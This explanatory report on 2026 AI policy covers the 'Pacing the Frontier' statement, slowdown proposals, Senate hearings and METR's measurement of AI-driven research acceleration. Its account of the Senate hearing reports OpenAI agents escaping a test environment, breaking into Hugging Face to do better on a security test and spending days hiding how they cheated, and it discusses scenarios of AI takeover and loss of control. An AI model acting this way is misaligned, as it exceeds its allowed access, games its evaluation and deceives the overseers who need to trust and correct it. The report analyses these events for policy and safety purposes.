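Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the growing support for a slowdown to April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, the Anthropic Institute published a post on AI that builds its own successors. The company warned that AI might soon do this without meaningful human oversight, a forecast based on its own workplace, where Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code. It also became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, though the proposal would not bind any developer until such a mechanism existed.

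On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to do better on the security test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause its model training.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They gave no date or probability, and said it was hard to predict how much progress would speed up. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".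 Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which suggests that about one in ten employees had signed at Anthropic, one in thirty at OpenAI, and one in fifty at Google and Google DeepMind.

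The signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research to safety, not doing less of it. All three could sign because the statement concerned an option that nobody had yet proposed to use.

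Nate Soares of MIRI thought that achieving this breadth had made the statement less candid than it should have been. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He is probably right, but leaving the word out meant that the statement settled very little about what should happen next.

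In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it was less clear how such automation would affect the speed of progress. The statement's wording allows for that doubt, so someone who expects chips to limit AI research could sign it without accepting the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

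### August: what pacing might mean in law

The AI Futures Project responded within about a week. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, sets out four rules that the American government could impose without waiting for a treaty:

| Option | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers |
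| Compute shares | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Risk limit | Stay below a set level of existential risk, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors |

The second option leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group would make companies publish the safety work instead. A company that used this share to make its models smarter would pay the full cost and give its rivals the result. But a company may keep its best code out of experiments it has to publish, which would make them less relevant to its best models. The group suggests starting at 5% and raising the share if the rule works.

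A nine-month delay matters most when progress is fast. If AI hardly speeds up AI research, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so people who doubt the intelligence explosion could accept this rule without giving up much. That makes it easier to defend to people who disagree about timelines than a rule based on a date.

The risk limit is the group's favourite in principle, and the numbers show how grave its authors think the situation is. They suppose that full-speed progress from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which good regulation might cut to about 40%. With three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is:

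1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 0.42, or 42%

If regulation stretched the same stage to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as development slows, or the extra time increases the danger it was meant to reduce. The total also depends on whether assessors can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and nobody has shown that they can.

The proposals rest on the team's own timelines, in which members' median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. Members were confident that aggressive pacing would be good once the Automated Coder arrived. Some thought starting immediately was clearly worthwhile, while others thought it neutral or only slightly good, but they all wanted the government to begin with a moderate trial. The post described its ideas as tentative, and they did not bind any company or official.

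### September: the chief executives

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The first of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer.

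Amodei's most quoted forecast came from looking back at the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, summarised this as a takeover that could come in as little as six months. Amodei gave no probability. His scenario needs only somewhat better hacking by many agents at once, not superintelligence or even a Superhuman AI Researcher, so a reader who rejects every forecast of a fast takeoff could still share the worry.

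He proposed three steps, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out:

1. The leading companies give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops.
2. The companies, helped by the governments of democratic countries, agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder. Hardest of all would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

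Anthropic committed only to the first, which was already partly in place. The AI Futures Project had mentioned in August that METR already had employee-level access at Anthropic. The promise of permanent access is still valuable, because outsiders who work in a company every day should notice more than visitors do. But letting evaluators see how fast a company is moving does not in itself slow it down.

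Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". In July, Google researcher Stephanie Chan had already named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who publicly supported having the ability to slow down. That is a weaker position than saying companies should slow down now.

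In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were already pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 23 September, lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The proposed ban went much further than anything the chief executives had asked for.

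### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September at a hearing called "Rogue AI", where the Hugging Face break-in was the main example. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the account of Chris Painter, METR's president. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. He said the agents had also spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests.

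Kokotajlo told the senators he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said it could happen within two years. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, presented the break-in as a small version of what he feared. He said companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, and people would depend on AI-written explanations to understand what the swarms were doing. Neither he nor Hobbhahn described a scenario year by year.

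He asked for much more openness, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked for less computing power to go to AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and he suggested about 10%.

The formula economists use for research with limited chips gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Cutting experimental compute to a fifth, with the same researchers, would leave progress at 60% of its previous rate if labour and chips are perfect substitutes, 45% if the elasticity is 1 and 39% if they are complements. People who think chips are the bottleneck should expect the rule to slow progress most. The effect would grow as AI does more of the research, because the AI would need the same chips.

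This testimony was not binding on anyone. Kokotajlo wanted the government to intervene because he thought the chief executives who had called for pacing "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Such liability can make companies more careful, but it does little to deter a loss of control that would leave no court to award damages.

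### How much did the scenarios have to do with it?

The signatories' own explanations are the best evidence of why they signed the July statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), compiled by a GitHub user, reproduces the 70 public comments posted with the statement, and none of them mentions *AI 2027* or *AI 2040*.

Several describe what the writers had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, said that AI was doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier and now gave instructions to Claude. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said safety teams had to sprint every few months to deal with new risks. Anthropic cited its own June research when it endorsed the statement.

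The comments do include forecasts, but without their sources. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. An anonymous Anthropic employee said people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance beyond their control in two years or four. *AI 2027* may have influenced some of those experts, but so may other essays, conversations and internal results.

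Silence about the scenarios is weak evidence, though. Only one of the 70 comments names the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public a week before and which journalists treated as an obvious trigger. Commenters who left that out could easily have left out a story they had read the previous year.

There are a few documented connections between the scenarios and the calls to slow down. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had commented on *AI 2040*, signed the July statement, so at least one signatory knew the plan, though that doesn't show that it persuaded him. Vance had probably read *AI 2027*, but no link is documented between his reading and anything the administration did about pacing. Nor is any link documented between Amodei's essay and either scenario. The scenarios are most likely to have mattered in Kokotajlo's invitation to the Senate, since they had made him well known. But he named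 neither of them in his five-minute statement, and the hearing was about an incident they hadn't caused.

The influence of AI company employees on the forecasters is easier to trace. Largely because of the July statement, Kokotajlo became more optimistic and revised the probabilities he had given for *AI 2040*'s different plans. His group wrote its August proposals in response to the statement. The idea of reserving computing power for published safety research came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, another signatory.

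The timing also suggests that the scenarios weren't the main cause. *AI 2027* had been online for almost sixteen months when the statement came out, while Mythos, the June post and the break-in all came in the last four of those months. Coxon's resignation then brought the argument to the public in September, although Berkowitz thought Amodei's essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to it. The scenarios probably helped some people recognise what these events might lead to. How much difference that made is unknown, and the incidents and the evidence inside the companies are enough to explain most of what happened.

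### Self-interest and voluntary restraint

Amodei's critics doubted his motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay argued for stopping open-source AI and concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but objected to letting one of the racers set the rules. He wrote that Anthropic was winning. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

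The leading company gains if everyone slows down together, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it. Pacing might also be profitable for a while, since a company that has to use 70% of its chips for customers has more to sell and less to spend on training. The danger may still be real, but these incentives make a chief executive's support for pacing poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, and they are a reason for somebody else to set the rules. OpenAI accepts the need for outside rules in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which says no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

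Kokotajlo offered the senators a way to test companies' sincerity without judging their motives. If companies are really slowing down, the trend lines of their progress towards automated research will bend downwards. A company that wanted only favourable rules would have no reason to let that happen.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, took the view that companies may slow down without new rules. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. The July signatories had argued that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, and Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one makes a difference to Sacks's argument. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race, and score the results out of four:

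| A company's choice | Dilemma: rival slows | Dilemma: rival races | Shared fear: rival slows | Shared fear: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down without enforcement. But if both companies fear the race more than they value winning it, each would rather slow down provided the other does, and learning that the other feels the same may be enough for both to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly for this reason. He wanted to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing ways to do it before the government got involved.

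The statements of July and September make the second case more believable than it was in the spring. Even in that case, a company that slows down while its rival secretly races gets the worst result, so each needs a way to check on the other, and the details of checking are hard. Under the August rules, for instance, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and count the work as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy such data and would rely on embedded auditors and whistleblowers to catch those that did. Sacks may well be right about measures a company can take by itself without falling behind, but that doesn't make him right about limits that would lose it its place in the race.

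### "We're not going to see China pause"

Two senators at the September hearing repeated the objection Vance had made in 2025. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Amodei had once argued much the same, writing that authoritarian countries would keep going and that he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop.

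In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He argued that a country could go from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress without losing much strategic advantage, and that this could make AI much safer. He compared this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country with slightly fewer missiles can still retaliate, while a small delay in AI could lose everything if self-improving AI gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first. If self-improving AI gives no such advantage, there is less reason to slow down. Amodei's argument is strongest between these cases, where fast progress is dangerous but a few months' lead isn't decisive.

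The AI Futures Project thinks America could slow down for a while even if China refused to. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China came close. Pausing might lengthen the lead if companies used the time to improve security, since China could otherwise steal the more advanced models soon after they were finished.

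This answers the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead, but it provides only about a year, and that estimate comes from people who want the slowdown. It also requires an American government willing to stop and able to judge when to start again. The group treats a domestic slowdown as a first step, and hopes that China would follow or later accept a deal like the one in *AI 2040*.

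Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the premise, doubting that China's government, which strictly controls the internet, would let rogue AI agents loose in its economy. That is a good reason to expect Chinese rules on how people use AI, but a government can restrict public chatbots and still race to develop AI in a secret laboratory. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended an easier way to find out what China would do. American officials could use the two governments' existing dialogue about AI to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

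### What had changed by the end of October

Some companies had slowed particular projects. Besides pausing its training after the break-in, OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model involved. In August, it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. By mid-September, it had also postponed plans to sell shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. These decisions were voluntary, and the company could reverse any of them.

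The firmest restrictions that summer came from the government and had little to do with the pacing campaign. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. The July signatories were worried about how fast companies could build new models, but these measures only limited who could use finished ones.

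Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators access, but the companies had not agreed on a common limit on the rate of progress, and Congress had not set one. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for legislation, and it listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

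## November and December 2026: measured acceleration and forecasts for 2027

When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators a permanent place at Anthropic, a small team from METR had already spent a month there trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November, largely because of those findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027.

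### What METR measured

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

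The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since then, and compared the slopes. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, so the company had made almost two years of its earlier progress in one. The result depends a good deal on how one does the analysis:

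| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A one-off jump at Claude Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear answers, a limit that news reports tended to omit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

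The 1.4 in the third row is the hardest figure to reconcile with the headline. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

The last row comes from dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user. *dprkay's Shortform* redrew METR's graph to allow for the possibility that Mythos was just a much better model, which would raise the scores once without changing the rate of progress. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points well. dprkay's best guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had recently reached about double the old rate. The error bars are wide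 enough that the apparent pattern could be noise.

Nobody outside the company could have settled this from public releases. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone can be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, and that only adding the unreleased models rules this out. Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year since companies began releasing reasoning models. The recent trend in Anthropic's own index is about 29 points a year on dprkay's graphs.

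### The missing evidence

Faster progress can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them ranked it first. Anthropic redacted another researcher's preferred explanation, disclosing only that it was unrelated to AI.

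*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, though METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. This is plausible, and arguably responsible for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the removal means that no outsider can check the 80% figure.

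Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. It may be stronger, but METR also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone else examine the evidence.

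An episode from August shows why access was useful. Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

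The difference matters because two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

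### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that a doubling, though it sounds modest next to the multipliers in *AI 2027*, implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Her derivation has three steps.

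It starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute keeps to its old trend, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed:

speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / s

Here s is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If s was a half, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress, and if it was two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, later gave some support to the lower half of that range. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities,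 which would make s larger than a half.

Next, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine in the simplest way economists use, the case with an elasticity of 1:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(experimental compute × labour)

With compute on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. This step is the most sensitive to its assumptions. The same calculation gives quite different answers if one of them fails:

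| Assumption | Labour needed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 4 to 9 times |
| Labour fully replaces chips (perfect substitutes) | 3 to 5 times |
| Labour and chips are complements (elasticity about 0.7) | 5 to 22 times |
| Experimental compute is at twice its old trend | 2 to 4.5 times |
| Overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 to 3.2 times |

The third row shows that the more a shortage of chips holds research back, the more AI must already be helping researchers to produce the doubling METR measured. Someone who believes in this bottleneck but finds a 22-fold gain absurd should therefore doubt the doubling, or look for extra chips that could explain it.

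Finally, ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and extra compute made up for this. Suppose each year of algorithmic progress at the old pace raises the labour needed for the next by half, and hiring covers exactly that increase. At 2.5 times the old pace, the labour needed grows by a factor of 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8, in a year, while hiring still covers only a factor of 1.5. AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.8, so the uplift required grows from 6.25 at the start to about 11.5 a year later. Cotra settled on roughly ten for the present. If the acceleration is more recent than she assumed, as dprkay suspects, this correction is smaller and the estimate stays closer to 4 to 9.

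An uplift of ten means more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people get in each other's way and some work can't be divided. Cotra asks readers to imagine that every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. She notes that the figure fits the uplift of about twelve that staff report. The match offers limited reassurance, because the staff figure comes from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack.

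Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if better AI keeps speeding up the people who build the next AI, the "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires the uplift from AI to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition Davidson had illustrated with his two researchers and their papers. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether it will.

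### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors. They combined METR's two estimates into a single multiplier for the acceleration due to AI, and got 1.7. (Adding 80% of the 0.9 increase to a baseline of 1 gives 1.72.) In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

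The group estimates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although its authors had said for most of the year that events were running behind it. The scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms, so the comparison requires a conversion, and a different conversion would give a different lead.

Because the August model had failed, the forecasters turned to simpler methods:

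| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each new ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
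| Reported labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method gives September once one allows for uncertainty in its inputs. It assumes that progress won't speed up further, so its date doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion having begun. The December date for uplift per index point assumes that the staff's estimates are accurate, and the July date depends on the assumption that AI made no meaningful difference until a year ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the loop, which is the point in dispute.

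The staff estimates give the latest date, even though they are the evidence most open to exaggeration. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too cautious for these estimates. All five methods rely on the same recent acceleration, and most use data from a single company. If the true figure is closer to 1.4 than 1.9, most of the dates move later together.

The group also filtered random runs of its old model, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after the post, and AI's research taste had typically matched a median researcher's by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because most of the runs in the first selection had risen to 1.7 from below 1.2 over the same half-year and so were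 accelerating faster.

Filtering treats the measurement as a fact, which is a strong thing to do with a result the model considered nearly impossible. Take someone who fully trusted the August model and so gave 1.7 a 4% chance. Suppose that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if AI had really sped up progress this much, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. After reading the report, this person should believe in the speed-up with a probability of

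(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

That is six times the earlier figure, but still only a one-in-four chance. A forecaster has to stop trusting the August model to get to "likely in 2027", and Lifland and colleagues did. They looked for what was wrong with the model but came to no strong conclusion.

Their final forecasts rest on judgement as well as these methods. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

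### A forecast that comes with a demand

In the same post, the authors call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace frontier development. They would like an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement along the lines of *AI 2040*. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a SAR, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one and perhaps the model itself.

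Anyone who hopes to prevent an event has a motive to make it sound near, so readers have some reason to discount the group's date. But its record is a reason not to discount the date heavily. In December 2025, the same people held much the same views about the danger, yet they published a model that put the automation of coding years later than before, which led to embarrassing headlines. In November 2026, they opened with how badly their August forecast had done. If they had been choosing dates to suit a campaign, they would probably have acted differently both times.

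A subtler worry is that the forecasters used METR's estimate for Anthropic alone. With the figure for all developers, the part due to AI would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so there would be hardly any surprise to explain. Either choice is defensible, but people who already fear a fast takeoff will find the larger number easier to believe, even if they aren't trying to persuade anyone.

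The demand also depends less on the date than the post makes it seem. The group already wanted a moderate trial of pacing in August, when most of its members expected these developments later. Someone who expects SAR in 2030 can accept most of the case for that trial. If companies do pause, the trend in AECI over the winter should still show whether the acceleration continued until the pause.

### Who moved, and who didn't

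Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months at the current pace, and wanted to pause development until alignment and security were much better. Patel, impressed by AI's achievements in mathematics, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

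Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation graph and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that this research would plausibly be close to fully automated at the end of that year. The AI Futures Project used the same graph, so his date shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Mowshowitz was unimpressed by the surprise at METR's report and argued that anyone who changed their mind in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before the report, and people at the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. He put SAR in 2027 at a little under even odds, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He advised against plans that need more time than 2027 allows or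 that fail if nothing happens in 2027, which seems right whichever forecast one prefers.

The most detailed dissent came from Tadepalli, who had written a guide to METR's report that largely confirmed its findings. Two weeks later he explained why he had grown uncomfortable with it. He doubted that a superhuman researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. He also thought METR had ruled out faster growth in the wrong kind of compute. It was confident about the compute used in training, but it hadn't excluded faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, so he expected growth in experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help.

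Cotra's formula gives an effect of about the same size as his. Doubling experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or 1.41, and overall progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.3. Tadepalli took his figure of 1.24 from a more careful model by Greenblatt. One could argue that if researchers got more chips because of AI, AI deserves some of the credit for what the chips achieved. That may justify METR's 80%, but it doesn't justify an extrapolation, because Anthropic already used about half of its computing power for research, by the estimates Kokotajlo cited in September, and that share can at most double.

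Tadepalli also cited Google DeepMind's progress as evidence. Many people, including him, had stopped counting it as a leading developer because they thought Anthropic and OpenAI had better internal models and would use them to pull ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did extremely well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company with weaker AI shouldn't have caught up. He conceded that DeepMind might still be behind on unreleased models, which weakens his point considerably because the whole case for acceleration rests on such models.

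In September, Ramez Naam, who had called *AI 2040* a recipe for authoritarianism, made a sceptic's case against runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The question in his title is still fair after METR's report, because in an explosion each speed-up has to produce a larger one, and METR measured only one increase in the rate of progress. Steady progress at twice the old rate would bring every later milestone closer without being an explosion. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on Naam's question, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

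### What OpenAI measured

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

This measures real work, and the agents look weaker on it than they do on tests. Succeeding at slightly under half of such tasks corresponds to a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours. In February, METR had measured about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on well-defined software tasks that a program can grade. The two figures involve different companies, models, tasks and standards of success, so the gap is only suggestive, but critics of time horizons had predicted a gap in this direction.

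Results also vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching over training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Such uneven abilities limit how much agents can speed up the whole job. Suppose a researcher splits a ten-hour day equally between the two tasks, and each success takes her no time while each failure leaves her the full task. She still has 4.8 hours of work, so she is about twice as fast. Perfect agents for the training runs would raise that only to 2.7 times. To make her ten times as fast, agents would have to be good at nearly everything she does.

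OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli used this to test Anthropic's uplift figures. He had earlier assumed that AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, which in Greenblatt's model is enough to explain most of METR's result. In that model, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. He doubted that anyone there would say so. OpenAI's median answer of 40% of headcount implies that AI makes each researcher √(1 / 0.6), or about 1.3, times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

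This is the best argument so far against an uplift of ten, because people answer more soberly when they have to name a price. But GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, so the question leaves out whatever they gained before December 2025. The question also concerns OpenAI, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic. Tadepalli thought the true uplift was higher than 1.3, though not by much. A figure between his and Cotra's would fit most of the evidence, but that range covers both an ordinary technology boom and the first months of *AI 2027*.

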